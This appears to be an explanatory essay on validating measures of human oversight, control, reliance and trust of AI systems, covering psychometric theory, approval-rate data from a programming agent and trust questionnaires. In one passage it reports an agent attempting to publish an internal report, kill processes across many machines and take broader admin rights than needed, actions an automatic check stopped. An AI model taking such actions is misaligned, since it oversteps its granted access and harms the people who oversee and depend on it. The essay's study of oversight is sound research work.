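# How to validate measures of human control, reliance and oversight quality in AI interaction research

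## What these measures are and what it means to validate one

Measures of human control, reliance and oversight quality turn what people say, decide or do around an AI system into numbers. Researchers use the numbers to compare ways of supervising a system, and companies cite them to argue that a product is safe. Validating a measure means gathering evidence on whether its numbers support the conclusions people draw from them. Psychologists and educators have argued for about a century over how to do this for school, aptitude and personality tests, and most of what they worked out applies to AI oversight.

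Claude Code is a programming agent from Anthropic that can run commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it shows the developer a prompt to approve or reject before each action that needs permission. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. This figure doesn't prove human control, even though a person ruled on every action that came up, because it fits two very different situations. Perhaps the agent seldom proposes anything harmful, developers read each prompt, and 97% is about the right rate. Or perhaps developers stopped reading the prompts long ago.

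Anthropic leaned towards the second explanation and offered more evidence for it. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code submitted for approval, so they do push back on some things. The company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it had a commercial reason to welcome a low rejection rate. Even so, an approval rate that is the same for attentive and inattentive people cannot support a claim about control.

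Five kinds of measure recur in this field:

- In a questionnaire, people rate how much they trust a system or how far they felt in charge of it.
- A reliance score compares people's decisions with the AI's advice and with the right answer, to see whether they followed the advice when they should have.
- A detection test places known faults, or seeded errors, among a system's outputs and counts how many the overseer finds, the overseer being the person who monitors the system and can correct, stop or overrule it.
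- A log count tallies approvals, rejections or interruptions in a product's operating records, as the 97% figure does.
- A judge-model score comes from a language model that grades conversations or actions, as in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), where the model Claude rated 998,481 agent actions for risk and autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10.

### Reliability and validity

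A fever thermometer illustrates the basic terms. The construct is the attribute someone wants to measure, in this case body temperature. The score is the number on the display. If three readings within a minute are 37.9, 38.1 and 38.0 °C, the differences are measurement error, because the patient's temperature has hardly changed in that time.

Classical test theory, the standard statistical model of test scores, treats each score as a true score T (the average over endlessly repeated readings) plus an error E. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not error:

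reliability = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

Suppose the true temperatures of patients in a waiting room have a standard deviation of 0.8 °C and the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 0.4 °C. Reliability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.16) = 0.80. Among the healthy staff, whose true temperatures have a standard deviation of only 0.2 °C, the same thermometer's reliability is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.16) = 0.20. Reliability therefore depends on who is being measured as well as on the instrument, so an oversight test that distinguishes well between novices may do so poorly between experts.

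Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a stated interpretation and use of a score. If a thermometer always reads exactly one degree too high, it is no less reliable, but the conclusion "this child has a fever" will often be false. An accurate thermometer can support that conclusion, but not the conclusion that the child has a bacterial infection. So it makes little sense to call a thermometer or an override rate (the share of AI actions that a person rejects, changes or stops) valid without naming the interpretation and purpose.

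People who evaluate AI agents often skip even checking reliability. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed a hand-picked set of 55 papers on the subject and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected statistic of agreement between raters. Reporting one would not be enough to show validity because, as Caban points out, raters who all score the same distorted simulation can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing.

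### From criteria to arguments

In the first half of the twentieth century, testers commonly judged a test by its correlation with a criterion, an outcome that matters in its own right, such as later job performance. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, considered cases where no available criterion is good enough. They imagined a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they learn they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. But if someone claims the test measures proneness to anxiety, we also have to consider rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. Further findings can help decide between them. In the example, the test correlates .68 with an existing anxiety scale and .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social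 class or vocational aims, which counts against the ambition explanation.

A construct's nomological network is Cronbach and Meehl's term for the web of expected relations that link it to other constructs and, at some points, to things one can observe. For oversight quality, the network might include the predictions that good overseers catch more seeded errors, leave correct outputs alone, and do worse after a long run of harmless prompts. Anthropic's study bears on the last prediction. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, which is roughly the pattern one would expect if the score depends on attention.

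The thermometer example also comes partly from Cronbach and Meehl. People first accepted mercury thermometers because the readings agreed with what felt hot to the touch. The readings then proved more regular than touch, physicists explained why, and touch stopped being the criterion. Similarly, a supervisor's opinion may be the only check available for a new oversight test, and the test may eventually prove better than the opinion. Cronbach and Meehl were more critical of constructs that exist only as a scoring formula. Researchers had defined "empathy" as success in predicting another person's questionnaire answers, until a mathematical analysis showed that the scores also reflected several attributes of the judge unrelated to understanding that particular person. Formulas that compare a person's decisions with an AI's advice deserve the same analysis.

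Four decades later Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, combined the separate types of validity into a single judgement about the meaning and use of scores. He defined a score broadly, as "any coding or summarization of observed consistencies", and allowed it to describe groups, situations and institutions as well as people. Log counts and ratings of a whole human-AI team fit that definition. Messick also named two ways a score can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the measure leaves out important parts of the attribute. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than the attribute affects the scores. For example, a seeded error with odd formatting is too easy to spot, while one in an unfamiliar programming language is hard to spot for reasons unrelated to vigilance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 set of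 guidelines for experiments on people working with AI, applies both ideas. Its example of the first is outcomes that cover only the part of a job the model makes easier, and its example of the second is scores that rise because AI-assisted work is fluent or long.

Messick's scheme is so broad that a tester could gather evidence indefinitely. Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, made it workable with his argument-based approach. The tester writes down every claim that the proposed interpretation and use of the scores depend on, then evaluates those claims, ideally starting with the doubtful ones.

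### Five sources of evidence

The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) have published joint testing standards since 1966. According to NCME's *Testing Standards*, the 2014 edition, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, became free to access in March 2021. The *Standards* list five sources of validity evidence. A measure may not need all five, but every claim behind its use needs support, and strong support for one claim does not make up for missing support for another.

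Test content refers to how well a test's tasks match the construct. Anthropic describes three actions that its automatic check stopped inside the company. The agent tried to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site, to kill processes across about two thousand computing units, and to take full administrative rights when read-only billing access would have been enough. A detection test containing only destructive commands would cover only the attempt to kill processes. The test's designer should list the kinds of fault the agent produces, ask experts to sort the seeded errors into those kinds, and check whether any kind has no seeded errors.

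Response processes are what people do while they produce the score. Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate that many users click by reflex, but the rate alone is weak evidence for that claim about process. The time between prompt and click, eye movements or a few interviews would give more direct evidence. When raters or judge models assign the score, how they score is also a response process, since a model told to grade harm may be reacting to length or tone.

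Checking a measure's internal structure means looking at how its parts relate to each other. In the agent-autonomy data that Anthropic published in February 2026, newer users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Suppose a firm built an "engagement" index by adding manual approvals to interruptions. Because manual approvals fall with experience while interruptions rise, the index could stay flat even when people come to supervise very differently. Cronbach and Meehl accepted high correlation among the parts as support for a measure only where the theory of the construct says the parts should go together.

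Validity evidence can come from a score's relations to other variables. An overseer's detection score should agree with other measures of the same ability (convergent evidence), be largely unrelated to things like typing speed (discriminant evidence), and predict a criterion such as harmful errors stopped in real work. Anthropic had a model re-grade real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under the automatic check. This points the same way as the detection test. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions, so the difference could come from who uses which mode and for what.

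Consequences of use are the most disputed source of validity evidence. If an employer pays reviewers by their override rate, reviewers will override sound outputs, and the rate will stop reflecting judgement. This counts against validity because it changes what the score means. If reviewers instead resign because they dislike being watched, the employer has a reason to drop the measure, but the scores may mean the same as before. The *Standards* make this distinction by treating a bad consequence as evidence of invalidity when it can be traced to underrepresentation or irrelevant variance.

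### Kane's chain of inferences

Kane's approach also supplies an order in which to ask these questions. Between watching somebody do something and acting on a number lie four inferences:

observed performance → score → expected score over similar cases → attribute → decision

Anthropic's detection test shows how each can break while the others hold.

The scoring rule counted any rejection of the dangerous command as a catch. A tester who rejected it by accident, or who rejected everything, got the same credit as one who read and understood it. A better rule would also track how often testers rejected harmless prompts.

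*Generalization* is the inference from the observed score to the score expected over many similar cases. With 1,053 testers, the binomial margin is about two percentage points either way, so the average looks precise. The score is useless for judging an individual tester, because each saw only one dangerous command and scored either 0 or 1. The average also depends on when the command appears, since the rate fell from 17% to 5% over a session. Applying the 13.6% average to developers who work with an agent all day goes beyond the cases that produced it.

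*Extrapolation* is the inference from performance on test-like cases to the attribute itself. The testers worked in an environment made for the study, on code that was not theirs. Developers guarding their own production database might read more carefully, or might be busier and read less. A test of command prompts would also miss oversight at the planning stage, where people who reject 39% of plans may do most of their supervising.

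*Decision.* Anthropic used these results, including the finding that the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, to support replacing most prompts by default. Even if everything so far is correct, that decision also depends on other facts, such as how often the check stops harmless work and whether fewer, better prompts would have done as well. The company still advises developers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The advice depends on people checking more carefully when they know the stakes are high. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because it did not vary the stakes.

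Caban tries to quantify this kind of accumulation. In his model of agent evaluation, a process that loses 30% of the valid signal in task generation, 20% in simulation and 25% in judging keeps at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%. He presents the formula as a heuristic, and it should stay one, because nobody has a common unit for the "signal" lost at such different stages. Kane's weaker claim, that a decision has no support if any one of the inferences behind it has none, is easier to defend.

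### Disputes over what validity is

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) rejects the view that validity is a matter of arguments about interpretation and use. It proposes a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Researchers need evidence to find out whether a test meets these conditions, but the test's validity doesn't depend on that evidence. On this definition, a thermometer is valid because heat makes the mercury expand, and it would be valid even if nobody had ever run a validation study.

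If oversight quality means how much overseers' monitoring and intervening reduces harm, then it is a joint effect of people, interface and AI system. It comes after errors are caught, so it can hardly cause a tester's score on a detection test. Attention and knowledge of what a command does could cause that score, so by Borsboom's standard the test might be valid for those abilities but not for oversight quality. This seems a sensible limit on what to call the score, but it does not settle whether a company should act on it, because even a very good test of attention can be a poor basis for deciding who may supervise an agent alone.

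Shepard (2016) defends the *Standards* on this point. She treats interpretation and use as one idea, because people design tests for particular uses and should examine them for those uses. Her position seems more practical for oversight scores, since people almost always compute them for a practical purpose. Researchers can still ask Borsboom's question about what causes the scores within her framework, by requiring evidence on response processes.

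Operationalists object that the procedure defines the quantity and that talk of a hidden attribute adds nothing. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. Cronbach and Meehl were answering later versions of this view, including Anne Anastasi's remark that claims going beyond a test's criterion are "pure speculation". The view survives in industry, where Hogan Assessments, a publisher of personality tests, argues that no anatomical structures correspond to the traits psychologists propose, and that a measure of sales performance is valid if it predicts sales performance. Hogan has a commercial interest in this position because it sells predictions, but that doesn't make the position wrong. If a low override rate reliably came before incidents at a given firm, the firm could use it as a warning without any theory of oversight. Operationalism also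 encourages modest reporting, such as "143 of 1,053 testers rejected the command" rather than "human oversight is 13.6% effective".

Cronbach and Meehl argued that people who use tests need constructs because they have to predict behaviour in situations where nobody has yet measured the correlation between test scores and that behaviour. Such situations are common in AI oversight. Serious incidents are rare, so it takes a long time to establish how a measure correlates with real harm. By then the firm may have replaced the model, the interface and many of the reviewers, and the correlation may no longer hold.

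## Defining control, reliance and oversight before measuring them

Anyone choosing a measure should first write down what its score should mean, whose behaviour it describes and which decision it will inform. For example, a software company testing how well its developers oversee a programming agent might write: "The score estimates what share of the agent's harmful commands our developers stop during ordinary work, and the security team will use it to decide which commands still need a person's approval." A statement such as "The score measures human control" would be useless, because almost any number involving people would fit it. The company can check the more specific statement by testing its own developers in conditions like their ordinary work, with the kinds of commands the agent really produces. The test doesn't need to rank individual developers. Deciding later who may work without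 a second reviewer would require a new statement and probably a much longer test.

The definition should come first because people are tempted to define a concept by the data they already have. A firm that logs approvals, for example, can easily end up defining control as whatever the log contains, which leaves no basis for objecting that the log omits something.

### Five constructs that people merge

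Discussions of "keeping humans in control" conflate at least five concepts. Control is the overseer's actual power to determine or change what the system does, and perceived control is the feeling of having that power. Trust is an attitude towards the system. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's output, and it is appropriate when the person follows correct outputs but not wrong ones. Oversight quality is how much overseers reduce harm by monitoring the system and intervening.

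The table below distinguishes the concepts in each pair, using examples of a radiologist who checks an AI tool that flags bleeding in brain scans. The examples of the button that doesn't work, the overseer with bad intentions and the overrides that make someone feel needed are adapted from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). The other examples are invented.

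| Pair | A case that separates them |
|---|---|
| Control and perceived control | The override button has stopped working and the radiologist hasn't noticed. |
| Control and trust | A trainee trusts the tool completely but has no permission to change its reports. |
| Control and reliance | The radiologist can overrule any finding and accepts them all. |
| Control and oversight quality | She can overrule any finding and uses this to move her private patients up the queue. |
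| Perceived control and trust | She feels in charge because she distrusts the tool and reads every scan first. |
| Perceived control and reliance | She sets the alerts and the order of the scans, feels in charge, and accepts every finding. |
| Perceived control and oversight quality | She overrules correct findings now and then to feel needed. |
| Trust and reliance | She distrusts the tool but follows it on night shifts, when she has no time to read the scans. |
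| Trust and oversight quality | Two radiologists trust the tool equally, but only one knows which kind of scan it gets wrong. |
| Reliance and oversight quality | Two radiologists each reject 10 of 100 findings. One rejects the ten wrong ones, the other picks ten at random. |

In the last case, both radiologists have an override rate of 10%, but the one who picks at random catches, on average, one error and overrides nine correct findings.

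Such cases prove only that the constructs can differ. Researchers still have to measure how often they differ and by how much. In a workplace where trust and reliance are almost perfectly correlated, a trust questionnaire might be a tolerable substitute for counting the decisions in which people relied on the AI, but researchers would have to show that first.

### Accounts of oversight

Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably. They arrive at four conditions:

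- *Causal power*: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including which action would avert the risk.
- *Self-control*: the overseer can decide on an action and follow through, which someone exhausted or numbed by a dull job may be unable to do.
- *Fitting intentions*: the overseer wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for other people's interests.

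A measure built on this account would have to include a live test of the stop and override functions, within the seconds available. It would also have to include questions for the overseer about what the system is doing and what they would do next, a record of their attention over a full shift, and evidence about their motives. Motives are the hardest to measure because few people will report bad ones, but a tester can look for conflicting duties, as when a hiring manager must both guard against unfairness and invite only the best candidates.

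Each of the four conditions is plausibly necessary. Whether they are enough together is less clear, because the definitions ask for "sufficient" power and knowledge. Whenever an overseer misses an error, one can say afterwards that they lacked sufficient knowledge, so no case could count as a counterexample. To avoid this, testers would have to fix the required level in advance. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given context.

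In the summer of 2025, participants in a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, discussed the same four conditions. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, defines oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system runs, to reduce risks sufficiently. Participants proposed metrics for the overseers (knowledge, motivation, mental load), the support tools, the organisation and the AI system itself. The metric closest to the definition compares the system's performance with and without oversight. Most of the others concern the causes of good oversight or its burdens. One working group added that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement, so a validation study can't supply the threshold by itself.

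*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) develops the seminar's work into a framework in which oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Suppose an unsupervised tool would make 20 harmful errors in 1,000 scans. Overseers stop 14 of these but introduce 2 new ones by overruling correct findings. Eight harmful errors remain, so oversight has cut them by 60%, even though the overseers caught 70% of the tool's errors. Measuring effectiveness this way requires estimating what would have happened without the overseers and counting the harm they cause.

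The framework also distinguishes three levels of ambition. In handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, they find bad outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy requires appropriate reliance, up to the point where person and system together outperform either alone. We can learn little about synergy from a test of handover. For diagnosis, Gaube and colleagues list five preconditions. Monitoring requires that relevant cues are available and that overseers notice them and interpret them correctly. Intervening requires that overseers can act and that a workable action exists. Oversight may be spread over front-line staff, developers and compliance officers, so the right unit to score is sometimes a whole organisation.

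These accounts can lead to opposite conclusions about the same overseer. An alert, well-informed and well-meaning overseer of a system that never errs meets all four of Sterz's conditions but reduces no harm, because there is none to reduce. It seems best to use "oversight quality" to mean the reduction in harm and to treat the four conditions as its causes. Otherwise a firm could report excellent oversight by citing good training and working buttons, without evidence that anyone had ever stopped an error.

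### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two necessary conditions for it. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires that an outcome can always be traced back to at least one human along the chain of design and operation. Someone who is "in the loop" but presses a button by reflex when a light comes on does not have meaningful control.

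Tracking means that the system would have behaved differently if people's reasons had been different. To measure it, a tester would have to vary the reasons and watch the system, for example by telling a scheduling agent that a client has a hospital appointment and seeing whether it still moves the meeting to that hour. Approval counts don't measure this. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a case study of Tesla users, distinguishes four levels of reasons: moral (respecting regulations), strategic (going home), tactical (overtaking) and operational (steering). A measure should cover more than one level because, as *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out, a system can track immediate reasons perfectly but fail to track distant ones. For example, an agent might send every email its user asks for, promptly and in the right tone, and still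 ruin the negotiation the user hoped to win with them.

Tracing requires different evidence because it concerns designers and managers as well as the person operating the system. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviews attempts to make it measurable, including a model for automated driving that scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. But *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the original account allows for degrees of control. If control is all or nothing, "60% meaningful control" is meaningless, and a measure should give a yes or no for each condition. Researchers who want to report a percentage would first have to defend a graded version of the account.

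A driverless train could in principle satisfy tracking and tracing with nobody watching it. It would then be under control in that sense, but without oversight in Gaube's sense. So a score designed to measure one doesn't support a claim about the other.

### Gathering content evidence

Once the definition is written down, the designer can gather content evidence and check the measure for Messick's two faults, underrepresentation (missing parts of the construct) and construct-irrelevant variance, or *contamination*. For example, Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after each override may let through outputs they would otherwise reject. The override rate would then partly reflect reluctance to file reports.

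Test designers usually start with a table that lists the facets of the construct down the side and the items or tasks along the top, and they mark which item bears on which facet. An empty row means that no item covers that facet. An item that fits no row, or that also depends on something outside the table, may need to be removed. Sterz and colleagues used a similar table to relate sixteen factors, such as training, exhaustion and time pressure, to their four conditions. They wanted to help designers improve oversight, but a test designer could reuse the layout.

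Next, experts rate the items. In 1975 Charles Lawshe, an industrial psychologist, proposed asking each expert whether an item is essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. His content validity ratio is

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of experts and n the number who call the item essential. It runs from −1 (nobody does) through 0 (exactly half do) to 1 (everybody does). Suppose ten radiologists judge items for a test of the brain-scan tool's overseers. Nine call "the tool misses a small bleed" essential, which gives (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8. Five say so of "the tool mistakes a harmless calcification for a bleed", giving 0, and two of "time taken to close the alert window", giving −0.6.

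With a small panel, an item can appear strongly supported by chance. Eight "essential" votes out of ten give a ratio of 0.6, but ten experts tossing coins would produce at least that many votes about 5.5% of the time, or for around two items in a list of forty. A more basic weakness is that experts rate only the items they are shown, so every item can have an excellent ratio even if the test omits half the construct. The panel should therefore see the written definition and answer an open question about what is missing.

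*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred other approaches, such as learning where the AI was weak and checking there for wrongly awarded points, or concentrating on borderline cases. A score based on the share of outputs reviewed would therefore reward the approach that participants liked least.

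The workshops also produced four requirements: a clear role, insight into how the AI decides, a meaningful contribution, and exchange with colleagues and the AI. But Faas and colleagues wanted to design interfaces, and what overseers need isn't automatically part of what oversight quality means. A sense of contributing, for example, may help people stay alert, which would make it a cause of good oversight rather than part of its definition. The task was also a short simulation, so interviews with people who oversee a system every day could add what happened in their last real intervention, what they noticed first, and which errors they learned of only later.

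### What one analysis of 194,955 questions covers

A facet table can also be applied to existing tests. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to consider. It found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research, and five on autonomy. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate. Of the 844 questions in the loss-of-control category, 813 were classified under misalignment with human intent, but on inspection these mostly tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

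Caban overstates the finding by citing it as zero coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus". Prandi and colleagues examined six benchmarks, chosen mainly because large developers often report them. These test general knowledge, reasoning, common sense, truthfulness and social bias, and include the expert-written Humanity's Last Exam. Prandi and colleagues state that the selection isn't exhaustive and that companies also commission specialised evaluations, which are often confidential. Public tests relevant to the subject do exist. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 public benchmarks into four risk categories, including loss of control.

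Prandi and colleagues used a language model to sort the questions. On 597 questions that experts had also labelled, its agreement with them beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. This agreement is little evidence that the zero counts are right. If the corpus has hardly any questions on evading oversight, the expert sample would have had few or none, so it couldn't test whether the model would label one correctly. The zero counts are believable mainly because of what the six benchmarks contain. The model also made errors in a large category, assigning 9,502 questions to processing images, sound and other media when most of them only describe such things in text. Prandi and colleagues themselves call that total highly misleading.

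These benchmarks test models, so even full coverage would not have made them measures of oversight quality. A model's ability to hide its actions makes the overseer's job harder, but a measure of oversight also has to include the overseer.

### A hypothetical operator control index

Imagine a company whose AI agent handles refunds. Each operator runs one copy of the agent and also oversees it. The company publishes an operator control index, the plain average of three numbers from 0 to 100:

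index = (A + O + F) / 3

A is the approval share, the percentage of the agent's actions that wait for the operator's approval. O is the override rate, and F is the operator's own rating of how much in control they felt. (Had the company defined A as the percentage of actions approved, then A and O would add up to 100 whenever every action needed a ruling, and only the feeling would move the index.)

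Ten per cent of the agent's actions are wrong. Ana reviews 90% of the actions and overrides every wrong one she sees and no others. The company computes O on reviewed actions, so her O is about 10%. She knows how much she might miss and rates her control at 50, which makes her index (90 + 10 + 50)/3 = 50. Ben also reviews 90%, rejects a fifth of them at random and rates his control at 70, so his index is 60. He scores ten points higher than Ana even though he lets through about four in five of the errors he reviews and blocks many correct refunds.

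A facet table shows why:

| Facet | Approval share | Override rate | Felt control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Partly | Partly | No |
| Epistemic access | No | No | No |
| Self-control | No | No | No |
| Fitting intentions | No | No | No |
| Tracking of wider aims | No | No | No |
| Tracing to a responsible person | Partly | No | No |
| Harm prevented | No | No | No |

The approval share shows that a checkpoint exists and that the company has assigned someone to it. Overrides are evidence of causal power only if a rejection stops the refund, and the log may also count clicks on a reject button that does nothing. The index doesn't distinguish justified overrides from mistaken ones. Besides being incomplete, it is contaminated by the agent's error rate. If the developer halves that rate, Ana's override rate drops to about 5 and her index to 48.3, although she works exactly as before.

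Would better components rescue the average? That depends on how they relate to the construct. In a *reflective* measure, one attribute causes all the component scores:

component score = loading × attribute + error

The loading says how strongly the attribute affects that component. If vigilance makes people better at spotting wrong amounts, wrong recipients and forged receipts, scores on the three should rise and fall together. Averaging them cancels some of the error, and dropping one costs precision without changing the meaning much. In a *formative* index the components make up the quantity instead:

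index = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Socio-economic status is the standard example of a formative index when researchers build it from income, education and occupation. The components needn't correlate, so a low internal-consistency statistic doesn't count against the index. But dropping a component changes what the index means, and researchers have to justify the weights. Under the causal definition of validity that Borsboom and colleagues defend, only a reflective measure can be valid, because no underlying attribute causes a formative index's scores.

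The operator control index fits neither pattern. Company policy largely sets the approval share, the override rate depends on the agent's errors as well as the operator's judgement, and felt control may depend on the screen design, so no single attribute plausibly drives all three. The three also don't together make up control, because feeling in control is not part of having it. The index therefore has no basis for weighting them equally.

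A formative index of Sterz's four conditions would make more sense, but a plain average is still the wrong rule. An operator who scores 95, 90 and 85 on three conditions and 0 on causal power averages 67.5 but can't stop anything. If every condition is necessary, the lowest score is more informative than the mean. The choice can matter a good deal. Emmerson and colleagues scored 18 AI models on reworded and more realistic versions of each benchmark question. When they counted each model's worst result per question instead of the average, safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Some drop was inevitable, because a minimum can't exceed the mean and random error alone lowers the minimum of several scores. The same would happen to an operator's lowest score, so a company that uses the minimum needs to measure each condition fairly precisely and should publish all four scores alongside it.

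## Questionnaires on trust and felt control

The refund company's index measured felt control with a single question. One question is quick to answer, but the score depends heavily on how each person interprets its wording. Averaging the answers to several questions about the same attribute cancels some of that error, and the pattern of answers gives evidence about what the questions have in common. A questionnaire built this way is called a scale, and its questions or statements are called items.

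### From items to a scale

Designers usually write more items than they need, based on theory or interviews. *Development and Validation of a Basic Psychological Needs Scale for Technology Use*, for instance, describes ten interviews that supplied items on users' sense of autonomy and other needs. A few people then answer the draft in a pilot and explain how they understood each item. If the refund operators read "I was in control of the agent" as "I was responsible for the agent", the company should rewrite the item before it collects hundreds of answers.

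Researchers use exploratory factor analysis to find groups of related items. It treats the items as reflective measures, so each answer depends on one or more unobserved factors, each with its own loading, plus error. With standardized answers and one factor, the predicted correlation between two items is the product of their loadings. Items that load .8 and .7 should correlate .56. If they correlate .75, they share something besides the factor. The analysis estimates the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations, without researchers specifying in advance which items belong together. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis, in which they generate random data of the same size and keep only the factors that explain more variance than the random ones.

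In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers decide beforehand which items load on which factor, then check how well that model reproduces the correlations among the items. They need new respondents for this because an exploratory analysis also fits chance patterns in its own sample. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) follows the usual practice of using separate samples, with 455 people in the exploratory analysis and another 479 in the confirmatory one. The confirmatory analysis compared a model with three kinds of trust against a model with only one.

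*AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* (2025) reports a randomized trial that used a new scale of perceived control. The researchers settled on four items after collecting the data, and one factor explained 66% of the variance in those items. That figure is probably too high, since they chose the items partly based on the same data. The trial's main result may still hold, because choosing items that agree with each other favours neither the AI tutor nor the human teacher. But the scale should be tested on a second sample before anyone else uses it.

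### Internal consistency

Coefficient alpha, also called Cronbach's alpha, estimates reliability from a single round of answers. For a scale of k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

When items rise and fall together, the variance of their total is much larger than the sum of their separate variances, and alpha approaches 1. For example, if four items each have a variance of 1 and every pair correlates .5, the total has a variance of 4 + 12 × 0.5 = 10. Alpha is then 4/3 × (1 − 4/10) = .80, which many researchers call good.

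Alpha rises with the number of items as well as with their agreement, so a long scale can have a high alpha even if it measures two unrelated things. For example, a scale might have six items about the agent's accuracy and six about the operator's workload. If items on the same topic all correlate .7 with each other, but no accuracy item correlates with any workload item, the total score has a variance of 12 + 60 × 0.7 = 54, and alpha is 12/11 × (1 − 12/54) = .85.

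Alpha equals reliability only if every item reflects the attribute equally strongly and the items' errors are unrelated. Omega does not require equal strength. It uses the loadings from a factor model to estimate the share of variance in the total score that comes from the common factor. Omega is usually the better choice, but it depends on the factor model being right, so researchers have to check the model first.

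Many papers don't report how well their questionnaires performed. Vereschak and colleagues (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, found that only 14 of 34 papers with trust questionnaires reported any statistics on this. *Measurement practices in user experience (UX) research* (2024) reviewed 60 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction, of which 20 reported alpha, one reported omega and four reported a confirmatory factor analysis.

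Even papers that report more evidence can overinterpret it. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) presents a four-factor trust scale and cites omega values above .90 and high loadings as evidence of "convergent validity". These results show that items within the scale correlate with each other. Convergent evidence in the sense of the *Standards* would be a correlation with a different measure of trust.

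### Fit indices

A confirmatory model never reproduces the observed correlations exactly. Researchers summarise the mismatch in a statistic called chi-squared (χ²), but with large samples its significance test rejects almost any model, so they rely on three other indices:

- *RMSEA* (root mean square error of approximation) is √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))], where N is the number of responses and df, the degrees of freedom, is the number of ways the data could have contradicted the model. It therefore penalises models that fit only because they are complicated. The usual cut-off is below .06.
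- *CFI* (comparative fit index) is 1 − (χ² − df of the model) / (χ² − df of a baseline in which no items correlate). It says how much of the baseline's misfit the model removes, and should be at least .95.
- *SRMR* (standardized root mean square residual) is roughly the typical gap between an observed correlation and the one the model predicts. It should be .08 or lower.

These cut-offs are conventions, and software often adjusts RMSEA and CFI when answers aren't normally distributed. The indices can also give conflicting results, as they did for the most widely used trust scale.

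### The trust scale of Jian, Bisantz and Drury

In 2000 Jian, Bisantz and Drury grouped words that people associate with trust in machines and used the groups to write a 12-item trust scale. Seven items express trust ("I am confident in the system") and five express distrust ("The system is deceptive"). People rate each item from 1 to 7. In the original data, trust and distrust correlated at about −.95, so the researchers treated them as opposite ends of one dimension. Many later users reverse-score the distrust items and average all twelve, while others compute separate trust and distrust scores.

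Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested which of these the data support when the system is an AI. Two earlier studies had already found separate trust and distrust factors. Spain and colleagues (2008) found them in a study of automation. Perrig and colleagues (2023) found them with an AI that valued real estate, but the two-factor model fit acceptably only after they dropped two items. The AI in that study also always behaved well, and little was at stake.

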